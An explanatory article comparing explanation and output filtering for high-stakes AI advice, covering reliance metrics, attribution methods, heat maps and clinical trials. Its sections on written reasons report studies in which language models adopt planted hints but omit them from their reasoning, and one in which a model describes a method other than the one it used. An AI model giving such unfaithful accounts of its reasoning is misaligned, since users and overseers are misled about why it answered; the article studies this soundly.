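# Explaining AI decisions versus filtering AI outputs in high-stakes settings

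## What is the difference between explaining an AI decision and filtering it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems advise on medical diagnosis, lending and other matters where a wrong answer can do lasting harm, and all of them are sometimes wrong. Developers have two broad ways of limiting the harm. They can explain outputs so that users can notice mistakes, or filter outputs so that software detects them. An explanation accompanies an output and shows the user why the system produced it, for example by highlighting a region of an X-ray or listing the factors that weighed most. The user considers these reasons before deciding whether to act on the advice. An output filter checks an output after the system generates it and before it takes effect, then passes it, blocks it, repairs it or escalates it to a person.

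### One patient, one wrong score

Acute respiratory failure, in which a patient can no longer breathe adequately without support, develops in more than three million hospital patients a year in the United States. Three common causes need different treatments: antibiotics for pneumonia, intravenous diuretics (drugs that drain excess fluid) for heart failure, and steroids for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways. A patient may have several of these at once, or none. Early tests are often ambiguous, and doctors often start the wrong treatment, according to *Combining chest X-rays and electronic health record (EHR) data using machine learning* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2021). The paper introduces a model that estimates how likely each cause is from the chest X-ray, laboratory results, vital signs and demographic data. In the version shown to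 clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), the model scores each condition from 0 to 100, and any score above 50 counts as a positive diagnosis.

Suppose a man of 82 is struggling to breathe because of heart failure, and the AI scores pneumonia at 78, heart failure at 35 and COPD at 12. Such an error is plausible. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that researchers deliberately trained to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, and that picked up signs of age in the X-ray, such as bone density. Shortcuts like this also arise unintentionally. The 2021 model focused on pacemakers when scoring heart failure, which can inflate the score of a patient with a different problem. Errors are also common without shortcuts. When the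 cut-off was set so that half of the patients the model marked for pneumonia had it, the model found 81% of the pneumonia cases but also marked about 40% of the patients who did not have the disease.

A clinician who accepts the 82-year-old's scores will give him antibiotics he does not need and withhold diuretics he needs. Recommending the antibiotics is an error of commission, because the AI advises something harmful. Failing to recommend the diuretics is an error of omission, because the AI leaves out something the patient needed. If only errors of commission are counted, an AI that recommends nothing will look safest. Two recent benchmarks, or standardised tests, of AI medical advice therefore also measure harm from omission. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) does this by including a "do nothing" option, and *IatroBench* (2026) scores harm by commission and harm by omission separately.

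### Two ways to catch it

With an explanation, the clinician sees all three scores and a heat map over the X-ray, which colours the areas that most influenced the pneumonia score. The map highlights the ribs and spine but not the lungs. A clinician who understands it can reason that bone density is no evidence of infection, discount the 78, go back to the rest of the record and order diuretics. Regulators have hoped clinicians would use explanations this way. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) describes such guidance as intended to mitigate models' errors.

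It is reasonable to hope that an explanation will help a clinician overrule a bad score, because the clinician has examined the patient and heard his complaints, and the model has done neither. Nobody needs to know the right answer in advance. But the explanation must be faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what determined the output. The error must also be visible in the explanation, and the clinician must recognize it as a bad reason and act. The second condition is easy to overlook. If a model wrongly diagnoses pneumonia and its heat map highlights the lungs, the map gives the doctor no reason to object. When the 2021 model got a diagnosis wrong, its heat maps still highlighted appropriate parts of the anatomy.

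A filter instead checks the pneumonia score before the clinician sees it. If the filter classifies the score as unsafe, it can withhold it, and the screen then shows the other scores, with the message "the model defers to you" in place of the missing one. Withholding an output in a particular case and leaving the decision to the user is called abstention, selective prediction or deferral. The clinician doesn't need to understand heat maps or know how the model works.

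Filtering requires a machine that can recognise a bad output without knowing the diagnosis. Jabbour and colleagues acknowledge that selective prediction assumes such a mechanism exists. For their own study, they used diagnoses that physicians had established afterwards from the full records. That is a sound way to isolate how clinicians react to a withheld score, but a filter on a working ward has no such records to consult. A system may be able to detect a wrong score without being able to produce a better one, partly because a check can be much narrower than the task. For example, a rule that stops penicillin for a patient with a recorded allergy involves no diagnosis. Formal verification (mathematical proof that an output satisfies a precisely stated rule) is at least conceivable for rules that exact, but "this man does not have pneumonia" is not such a rule.

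After a filter withholds the pneumonia score, the clinician still has to decide whether the patient has pneumonia. Simulations of selective prediction usually assume that a clinician who knows the AI has abstained will decide exactly as if there had been no AI. The filter may also catch only one of the two errors. If it withholds the pneumonia score of 78 but shows the heart failure score of 35, it may spare the patient needless antibiotics but leave his heart failure untreated. Researchers have since tested both explaining and filtering with several hundred clinicians, and neither set of assumptions fully held.

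### Following and overriding

When an output reaches the user, the AI is either right or wrong, and the user either follows its advice or overrides it. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether to treat for pneumonia, that gives four outcomes.

| | User follows | User overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Correct decision | Wrong decision (underreliance) |
| **AI is wrong** | Wrong decision (overreliance) | Correct decision |

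Overreliance is following AI advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting advice that is right. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. These terms describe behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, so trust and reliance can differ. For example, a doctor short of time may follow a system she does not much trust.

Using the table requires deciding who was right, which in respiratory failure is itself a matter of judgment. Physicians who independently reviewed the Michigan records agreed about pneumonia only 78% of the time, so some of the AI's "errors" are debatable. The table also doesn't show what the user would have done alone. A clinician who had already settled on heart failure before seeing a high heart failure score is counted in the top left cell despite not having relied on the AI.

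For that reason, many researchers ask for a decision before the advice appears and again after it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found this two-step design in 20 of the 22 studies it reviewed. The design lets researchers pick out the cases in which advice could have made a difference, where the user's first answer was wrong and the AI was right, or the reverse. Switching to the AI's answer is correct reliance on the AI in the first case and a failure of self-reliance in the second. But *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) points out that people may anchor on their first answer, and that many real decisions include no unaided first step.

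### What final accuracy hides

The four outcomes combine into one figure. Let *p* be the AI's accuracy, *a* the rate at which users follow right advice, and *b* the rate at which they follow wrong advice. In a two-way decision, overriding wrong advice always yields the right answer, so

team accuracy = *p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·(1 − *b*).

Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and clinicians follow 90% of its right advice and 60% of its wrong advice. Team accuracy is then 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.40, or 80%. This is the same as the AI alone, because in every hundred cases the clinicians correct eight wrong recommendations and reject eight right ones.

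An explanation might make the advice more persuasive whether it is right or wrong, so that *a* and *b* each rise by five points. Accuracy would rise to 83%, but the gap between *a* and *b*, the simplest measure of how well users separate right advice from wrong, would still be 30 points. A different explanation might help users spot more of the errors, cutting *b* to 0.45 and leaving *a* unchanged. Accuracy would again be 83%. The table gives the counts for a hundred decisions.

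| | Right advice followed | Right advice overridden | Wrong advice followed | Wrong advice overridden | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 80 |
| Explanation that persuades | 76 | 4 | 13 | 7 | 83 |
| Explanation that helps users judge | 72 | 8 | 9 | 11 | 83 |

The persuasive explanation raises accuracy by three points only because the AI is usually right, and it also leads users to accept the AI's mistake for one more patient in a hundred. Raising the rates at which users follow correct and incorrect advice by *d* each adds *p*·*d* correct decisions and removes (1 − *p*)·*d*. The net change is *d*(2*p* − 1), which is negative when the AI is wrong more often than right. At *p* = 0.4, the same five-point rise lowers accuracy from 60% to 59%, whereas the explanation that helps users judge would raise it to 69%. A model that does well overall could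 still be only 40% accurate for one group of patients. For example, a model that mistakes old age for pneumonia might be that inaccurate for patients over eighty.

Schoeffer and colleagues derive the same slope, 2*p* − 1, for users who cannot tell right advice from wrong, though they consider only AI that beats chance, where following advice more often always raises accuracy. Their conclusion that an intervention can improve decisions purely by making people comply more holds more widely. Final accuracy therefore cannot show whether an explanation helped anyone judge the advice. A rise in the overall rate of appropriate reliance cannot show this either, because for yes-or-no decisions that rate equals accuracy. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) includes a similar warning about a gain it reports. Researchers have to report *a* and *b* separately. Accuracy was a measure in 16 of the 22 studies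 in the review by Raees and Papangelis.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that even the separate counts can mislead. In a variation on the first example, clinicians follow 88% of right advice and still follow 60% of wrong advice. In a thousand cases they make 216 errors, 120 by following wrong advice and 96 by overriding right advice. By the usual definition, overreliance is the bigger problem. But the clinicians working with the AI are right in 78.4% of cases, and they would have been right in 80% if they had always followed it, which suggests that they relied on it too little.

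Guo and colleagues propose separating how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it. They define the reliance level as the probability that a user takes the AI's recommendation when it differs from the user's own. They then imagine a rational chooser who sees the case and both recommendations and picks between them as well as possible. That chooser's expected score is *R*. *R*ₘ is the score of an equally rational chooser who must follow the AI exactly as often as the real user does, and *B* is the real user's score. *R* − *R*ₘ is the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely. *R*ₘ − *B* is the loss from following it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. To put results from different experiments on the same scale, they divide both losses by the most that a perfect combination of human and AI could gain over the better of the two working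 alone. An explanation that improves judgment should reduce the discrimination loss.

### Two senses of calibration

The word "calibration" has different meanings in discussions of explanation and filtering. A user is calibrated when their reliance on the AI matches its reliability in the case at hand, rather than on average. A clinician who follows an 80%-accurate AI on 80% of occasions, chosen without regard to the patient, matches its average reliability but gets only 68% of decisions right (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A calibrated user relies on the AI's score when it is likely to be right and disregards it when it is not. Explanations are meant to help users do this.

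A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy, so that about 80% of the patients it gives an 80% chance of pneumonia have the disease. Calibration is a property of groups and is weak evidence on its own that a model is useful. In the Michigan records, 31% of patients had pneumonia, so a model that gave every patient a 31% chance would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help a doctor distinguish one patient from another. Some scores also aren't probabilities. Jabbour and colleagues adjusted their model's scores so that 50 would mark a positive diagnosis for all three conditions, which means that a score of 78 is not a 78% chance. Calibration matters most for filters, because a simple way to decide when to abstain is to withhold the model's least confident scores. Such a filter can work well on borderline cases, but it would probably let the 82-year-old's pneumonia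 score through because that score is far from the border.

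## How are explanations produced, and do they describe what the model did?

The heat map could expose the 82-year-old's wrong pneumonia score only because it was faithful to what the model did. A map that coloured his lungs instead would have been more plausible, which is researchers' term for seeming coherent and convincing to a reader. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats plausibility, faithfulness and usefulness as separate qualities that need separate tests. Users can judge only plausibility from the screen alone. How likely an explanation is to be faithful depends largely on how the software produced it.

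### Models that people can read

Some models need no separate explanation, because a person can follow the whole calculation. A points score adds points for factors such as age and blood pressure, then compares the total with a cut-off. A rule list goes through a few if-then statements in order and stops at the first that applies. In both cases, the calculation shows the user exactly how the inputs led to the output.

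Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that high-stakes decisions should rest on models people can follow. The usual alternative is to train a black box, a model too complex to follow, and then build a simpler model to explain it. Rudin reasoned that if the simpler model matched the black box in every case, nobody would need the black box. The two must therefore differ somewhere, and the user cannot tell where. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) add in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that these simpler models tend to be least accurate near the boundary between one decision and the other, where a doctor with a borderline patient would most want help.

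Rudin also disputed the common belief that readable models must be less accurate, at least when the inputs are meaningful facts. Her example was a list of three rules that used only age, sex and criminal record and predicted rearrest in Florida about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use. The argument is harder to make for X-rays, because the input is a grid of pixels and no short list of rules about pixels will detect pneumonia.

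People can read a model correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the world. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Rich Caruana and colleagues, 2015) describes a model that had learned from hospital records that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. Someone who took the rule for a medical fact might have sent those patients home. Because the rule was visible in the model, the researchers could find and remove it.

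### Dividing a score among the facts

When a model is a black box, software has to estimate from the outside which inputs mattered. Feature attribution does this by giving each feature, or input fact, a number for its share of the output. The best-known version is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP applies a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

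Suppose a model scores pneumonia from age and temperature alone, and gives a feverish man of 82 a score of 78. The average score over all patients is 30. To measure the effect of age by itself, the software keeps the man's age, fills in the temperatures of many other patients and averages the resulting scores, which gives 70. Keeping his temperature and varying the age gives 50. The amount each fact adds to the score therefore depends on which one the software reveals first, and Shapley's rule averages over the possible orders.

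| Order of revealing | Added by age | Added by temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Age, then temperature | 70 − 30 = 40 | 78 − 70 = 8 |
| Temperature, then age | 78 − 50 = 28 | 50 − 30 = 20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 34 | 14 |

The two values add up to 48, the gap between the man's score and the average. For *n* features, the value of feature *i* is

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ].

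The sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out *i*. Here |*S*| is the number of features in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the average score given only the values of those features. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With 30 features there are more than a billion sets, so in practice software samples them or uses the model's structure.

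Shapley values divide the difference between this score and a typical one among the model's features. An attribution of 34 for age does not mean that the score would fall by 34 if the man were younger. Hiding his age lowers it by 28, and neither number shows what score the model would give a man of 70. A feature can also have a large value without having anything to do with the disease. Afroogh and colleagues point to suppressor variables, which are unrelated to the outcome but which a model needs in order to cancel out noise. For example, an X-ray model might subtract the exposure of the film from the apparent density of the lung. Exposure would then get a large attribution, which would accurately reflect how the model works even though exposure has nothing to do with pneumonia.

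### Heat maps on images

A single pixel tells a doctor little, so explanations of image models usually highlight regions. Grad-CAM, which Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017, is a common method. An image network passes the picture through layers of pattern detectors, and the last layer produces coarse maps, each recording where one learned pattern appears. For each map, Grad-CAM calculates how much the pneumonia score would change if each value rose slightly, and uses the average change as the map's weight. It then adds up the weighted maps, sets any negative totals to zero and stretches the result over the X-ray as colours.

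The result shows, at low resolution, where the patterns that raised the score were. In many networks the final maps are only seven squares by seven, so each square covers about a fiftieth of the picture. The result doesn't show what the model found there. A doctor who sees colour over the lower right lung will probably think of infection, but the model may have responded to a tube or a quirk of the scanner. The method also discards negative totals, so the result doesn't show signs that counted against pneumonia.

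### Similar patients and small changes

A system can also show past patients whom the model treats as similar. Partway through its calculation, a network turns each X-ray into a long list of numbers, and the software looks up the stored patients whose lists are closest. If four of the five nearest had pneumonia, a doctor might put the patient's chance of pneumonia at 80%, but the model may have matched them on age or on the hospital's equipment. In most systems the lookup also plays no part in the model's score, which would have been the same if the archive had been empty. Some models do use the examples to produce their output. A nearest-neighbour classifier takes a vote among the retrieved cases, and *This Looks Like That* (2019), co-written by Rudin, describes an image network that calculates its output from the similarity between parts of the picture and stored examples. It remains unclear,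 however, why the network counts two patches as similar.

Counterfactual explanations describe a change that would have led to a different decision. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed them in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). The software searches for an input that gets the other outcome and is as close as possible to the real one. For example, a lender's model might subtract half of an applicant's debt from her income and approve the loan if the result is at least 40,000. An applicant who earns 42,000 and owes 10,000 scores 37,000 and is refused. The lender could truthfully tell her that she would have been approved if her income had been 45,000, or if her debt had been 4,000.

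Both sentences are faithful in the sense that anyone can confirm them by running the model again. The applicant may still mistake income for the only reason, or take the explanation as a promise that she will be approved if she earns more. The lender may retrain the model before she reapplies, and a fuller model might also count years in the same job, which she would lose by moving to a better-paid one. A counterfactual would be useful for the 82-year-old, because any doctor would see the problem if his pneumonia score fell sharply when his age was changed to 79. But the biased Michigan model could pick up age from the X-ray, so the software would have to generate a convincing X-ray of the same man three years younger without changing anything else that mattered.

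### Reasons in words

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can write out their reasons. They produce text piece by piece, each piece depending on everything before it, so it matters whether the reasons come before or after the answer. Sun describes the difference using probabilities. With a chain of thought, the model first generates reasoning *r* from the question *x*, then an answer *y* from both, according to *p*(*y* | *x*, *r*). With a justification written afterwards, it generates *y* from *x* alone and then an explanation *z* according to *p*(*z* | *x*, *y*). The chain of thought can therefore influence the answer, while the later justification cannot, because the answer already exists. The justification supplies a good reason for the answer, which may not be the reason the model gave it.

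*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, traced the internal calculations Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for sums of a number near 36 and a number near 60. When asked how it got the answer, it described the standard method of adding the digits and carrying the one. The sum was right and the explanation was plausible, but it left out half of the method the model had used.

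A chain of thought has a better claim to be faithful, for which Barez and colleagues list these conditions: changing a step should be able to change the answer, the answer should depend on the written steps, and the steps should include every decisive factor. They also require the reasoning to be sound, which fits less well with the other conditions because a faithful account of bad reasoning would also be unsound. Users often cannot inspect the chain. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, note that many products hide it, show a summary written by a smaller model, or display only labels such as "analysing".

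Many researchers nevertheless assume that a model's written reasoning describes how it reached its output. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought that appeared between April 2024 and June 2025. Of the 35 on medical AI, 14 used the chain of thought in ways that would fail if this assumption were wrong.

### Do heat maps and attributions depend on the right things?

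Julius Adebayo and colleagues devised an early test of faithfulness in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They took a trained image network and replaced its weights, the numbers it had learned in training, with random ones, layer by layer. This erased what the network had learned, so a map that described its reasoning should have changed beyond recognition. With a method called guided backpropagation, the map barely changed, because its outlines came mostly from edges in the picture. Grad-CAM and simple gradient maps did change. Passing this test is only a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the model and still describe it incorrectly.

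*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that attributions from some methods can be no better than random guessing as a guide to how a model behaves. The result applies to methods that are complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's score for a case and its average score, and linear, meaning that the attributions for the sum of two models equal the sum of their separate attributions. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, another popular method, have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the range of possible models is moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

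Two models can give a feature the same attribution even if they respond to it in opposite ways. Suppose both models use only temperature to score patients for pneumonia, and equal numbers of patients have temperatures of 37, 38 and 39 degrees. Model A scores them 10, 78 and 92, and model B scores them 92, 78 and 10. The average score is 60 in both, so a patient at 38 degrees gets an attribution of +18 from either model. But one more degree would raise the score to 92 in model A and lower it to 10 in model B. An attribution of zero is also ambiguous, because it can mean that the model ignores the feature or that this patient's score happens to equal the average.

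The result concerns what *can* happen across a wide class of models. If a user already knows that a model responds linearly to each feature, the attributions do reveal the direction of each response. A user with a specific question, such as how the score responds to temperature, can also answer it by changing the temperature and running the model again.

Correlated features cause a different problem, which *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) states as a theorem with a computer-checked proof. When two features carry much the same information, training can produce equally good models that rely on different ones. A feature ranking that follows each model will then change when the developer retrains, and a fixed ranking will be wrong about some of the models. The only way to avoid both problems is to rank the features as tied. In the paper's example, a lender's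 model uses income and the debt-to-income ratio. If the lender retrains it 20 times on the same data, changing only the random starting point, income can rank first in about half the models and the debt ratio first in the rest. American law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants why, so the stated reason could depend on chance.

Caraker and colleagues found instability of this kind in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging the attributions of at least 25 models brought reversals below 1%, but it meant reporting ties. An individual explanation can still be correct despite the theorem. Income may have mattered most to the model that made the decision, but the applicant cannot conclude that income is the most important factor in the lender's data.

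### Planting a hint

Researchers can't directly observe a language model's true reasons, but they can test its explanations by giving it a known reason to choose an answer. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint very probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

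In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test whether models mention the hints they use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a longer explanation is not a sign of a more faithful one.

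*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models (which anyone can download), using 498 questions on academic subjects. Some hints cited a Stanford professor, some referred to an answer the model had supposedly given before, and others supposedly came from the answer key. When hints were given as text, the models switched to the suggested answer 10,276 times, and they acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and bigger models did not acknowledge hints more often than smaller ones. Models acknowledged hints about a supposed earlier answer least often, in 35.5% of cases.

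The higher figures are not evidence that models have improved. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, against 39% in Anthropic's, and Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a more generous definition of acknowledgment. Scores also depend on how faithfulness is judged. For hints that cited the professor, a procedure that began with a keyword search classified 97.3% of the reasoning as faithful. When Young asked a language model whether the reasoning depended on the hint, the figure was 53.9%. Evidently a model can mention the professor in passing and then present the answer as its own conclusion.

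Users may see even less. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A hospital that displays only the answer and a short rationale would therefore hide most of the disclosure that Young measured.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, ran the experiment on commercial models with 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. The hint was "The correct answer is option B."

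| Model | Chose the wrong hinted answer | Fall in accuracy | Explanation mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | Almost never |

Newer models have since replaced all three, and it is not very surprising that models trained to follow instructions obeyed an explicit instruction about the right answer. Their failure to mention that hint is more troubling. On a ward, the hint might be the doctor's own suspicion, typed into the question. If the model adopts it and then lists clinical reasons without saying where the answer came from, the doctor will mistake the answer for an independent second opinion.

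### Taking a reason away

Another test is to remove something the explanation cites and check whether the answer changes. Afolabi and colleagues had each model quote the part of the question behind each step of its reasoning, then blanked out the quoted passages one at a time. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes the study as workshop-scale and limited to multiple choice, but recommends extending its design to diagnoses in free text.

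Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test with 150 medical questions and six models, mostly small or older ones. Removing a cited concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time. One question concerned a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a malformed heart. GPT-4o-mini diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and cited five concepts, including the facial features and the heart defect. Removing the facial features left the answer unchanged, but removing the heart defect changed it, so Bolla and colleagues count the heart defect, but not the facial features, as a real reason for the diagnosis.

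That conclusion is premature, because removal tests cannot distinguish a reason that the model ignored from one that it used but did not need. A small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect all point towards DiGeorge syndrome, and a doctor who had weighed all of them might reach the same diagnosis with one missing. This may also explain the finding behind the paper's title, that cited concepts mattered less often for right answers (21.2%) than for wrong ones (39.8%). Right answers come mostly from easy questions, where several findings agree, while on a hard question almost any edit could change the answer. Bolla and colleagues instead suspect shortcuts. In the DiGeorge example, two of the concepts that passed the test, DiGeorge syndrome and an underactive parathyroid gland, are conclusions rather than findings in the case description, so it is unclear what was removed from the question when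 they were tested.

Hint experiments avoid the problem of redundancy, because the hint demonstrably changed the answer. But Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that any readable account of a calculation spread over billions of numbers must leave things out, so an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false. They took chains of thought that had failed the hint test and applied two other tests, replacing the whole chain with an ellipsis in one and making the model unlearn individual steps in the other. In some models, more than half of the failures passed at least one of these. For one small model, sampling 16 answers raised the chance of finding at least one chain that mentioned the professor to nearly 90%. Extra attempts made little difference for hints hidden in formatting or question data.

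Barez and colleagues agree that a chain of thought need not record everything, but they insist that it include the factors that decided the answer. For a doctor, this is the standard that matters. An explanation that omits the deciding factor is inadequate even if the rest of it is accurate, and few doctors will request 16 explanations in the hope that one includes it.

The alternative tests have weaknesses too. Sun reports that making a model unlearn irrelevant or shuffled text can also shift its score on the unlearning test. When she and her colleagues trained models to do better on one measure of faithfulness, the gains did not reliably carry over to other measures. Figures such as 10%, 23.3% and 69.7% therefore measure different things. Together they support a more modest conclusion, that written reasons often omit or misstate what influenced the answer and that readers cannot detect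 this from the text alone.

### Reasons a user can check

An unfaithful explanation can still be useful if it leads the user to evidence. Suppose an AI advises against diuretics and writes that the patient's BNP, a blood marker that rises in heart failure, is normal. The doctor can check the record. If the BNP is high, she has caught an error. If it is normal, she has learned something relevant about the patient, whether or not the model used the number in its calculation. In a study of AI-assisted fact-checking in Sun's thesis, participants generally regarded the underlying evidence as the most reliable basis for their judgments, ahead of the AI's explanation.

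The defence covers only claims that the user can verify, and a doctor can't verify how the model used the area under a coloured patch on an X-ray. The defence also lets the AI choose which evidence to cite. For the 82-year-old man, a language model could justify the pneumonia score by citing his fever and raised white cell count. Both might be in his record, and a conscientious doctor would confirm them and feel reassured. But neither would reveal that the score came from his age, or that the next patient over 80 would get the same diagnosis. The explanation has to be faithful to reveal that, and even then the doctor may not act on it, as trials with clinicians have found.

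## Do explanations help clinicians tell right advice from wrong?

In a trial published in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heat maps help clinicians catch errors like the one in the 82-year-old's case. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states and gave them written cases of acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and COPD were to be causes. They saw two cases without AI and six with a model's scores. In three of those six, the scores came from a systematically biased model. About half of the clinicians, picked at random, also saw heat maps with the scores.

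Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how far the AI moved that figure, in percentage points.

| | Scores only | Scores and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard model** | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| **Biased model** | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Clinicians who saw the heat maps avoided about two points of the 11.3-point loss, but they should have avoided much of it if the heat maps had exposed the bias. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the trial does not rule out a useful effect. But even a gain of 7.2 points would have left clinicians less accurate with the biased model than with no AI. With the standard model, the heat maps added 1.5 points, also small compared with the uncertainty of more than two points either way around each figure.

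The trial compares a standard model with a biased one, which is only roughly the same as comparing right advice with wrong, because the standard model makes some mistakes and the biased one gets some diagnoses right. The results therefore don't give *a* and *b*, the rates at which clinicians followed right and wrong advice.

Other trials of heat maps have been no more encouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated AI explanations in medical imaging. In one of the more rigorous studies, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans alone, then with an AI prediction, then with a heat map as well. The prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding the heat map raised it to 88.5%, a gain small enough to be due to chance. Another team ran a model with Grad-CAM heat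 maps in a working emergency department with 45 physicians. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. When researchers gave 28 clinicians progressively more detailed explanations of an AI's breast cancer findings, the clinicians understood the explanations less well and became less accurate.

### Written reasons for laypeople and doctors

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared heat maps with reasons written by a language model. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

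In the first of two experiments, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The researchers chose the photographs so that every participant received ten right AI predictions and two wrong ones. One group saw only the prediction and the model's confidence. The others also saw a Grad-CAM heat map, a set of similar images, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process images. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from decisions made without the AI to those made with it.

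| | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The explanations that raised accuracy most when the AI was right also lowered it most when the AI was wrong. Because participants had only two possible answers, each point of accuracy lost to wrong advice is a point added to *b*. The written explanation raised *a* by 4.8 points more than the bare prediction did, and *b* by 6.5 points more, so it made people follow the AI more often without helping them choose when to follow it. Their accuracy still rose because five in six predictions were right. If both effects stayed the same with a weaker model, people would be less accurate with the written explanation than with the bare prediction once the AI's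 accuracy fell below about 58%.

A separate image model classified each photograph, and GPT-4V then wrote reasons for that model's answer. When the image model misclassified an unusual mole as melanoma, GPT-4V described the mole's shape and colour in terms that fitted melanoma. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone.

The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task. They saw photographs of skin diseases and typed in up to three diagnoses, and the AI was right about 79% of the time. Xu and colleagues report that wrong advice had little effect on the physicians' accuracy, and that the prediction alone helped them most, by 25.8 points, compared with 17.7 for the written explanation. In the MIT news article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe states both findings without qualification,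 but both are weaker than they sound.

The bare prediction had an estimated advantage of 8.1 points over the written explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from 20.7 points in favour of the bare prediction to 4.4 points in favour of the explanation.

The finding that physicians resisted wrong advice has a more basic problem, which is that they had very little accuracy to lose. Wrong advice can reduce accuracy only if the doctor would otherwise have been right, and before they saw the AI's suggestions, the physicians put the correct disease first for only 11.5% of the photographs. A doctor who replaced a wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would look the same in these results as one who ignored the AI. Xu and colleagues also gave the task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did. That supports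 the idea that experience protects doctors from wrong advice, but part of the comparison counts people who were right only when the AI was right. On a task this hard, many people would fit that description without having followed the AI.

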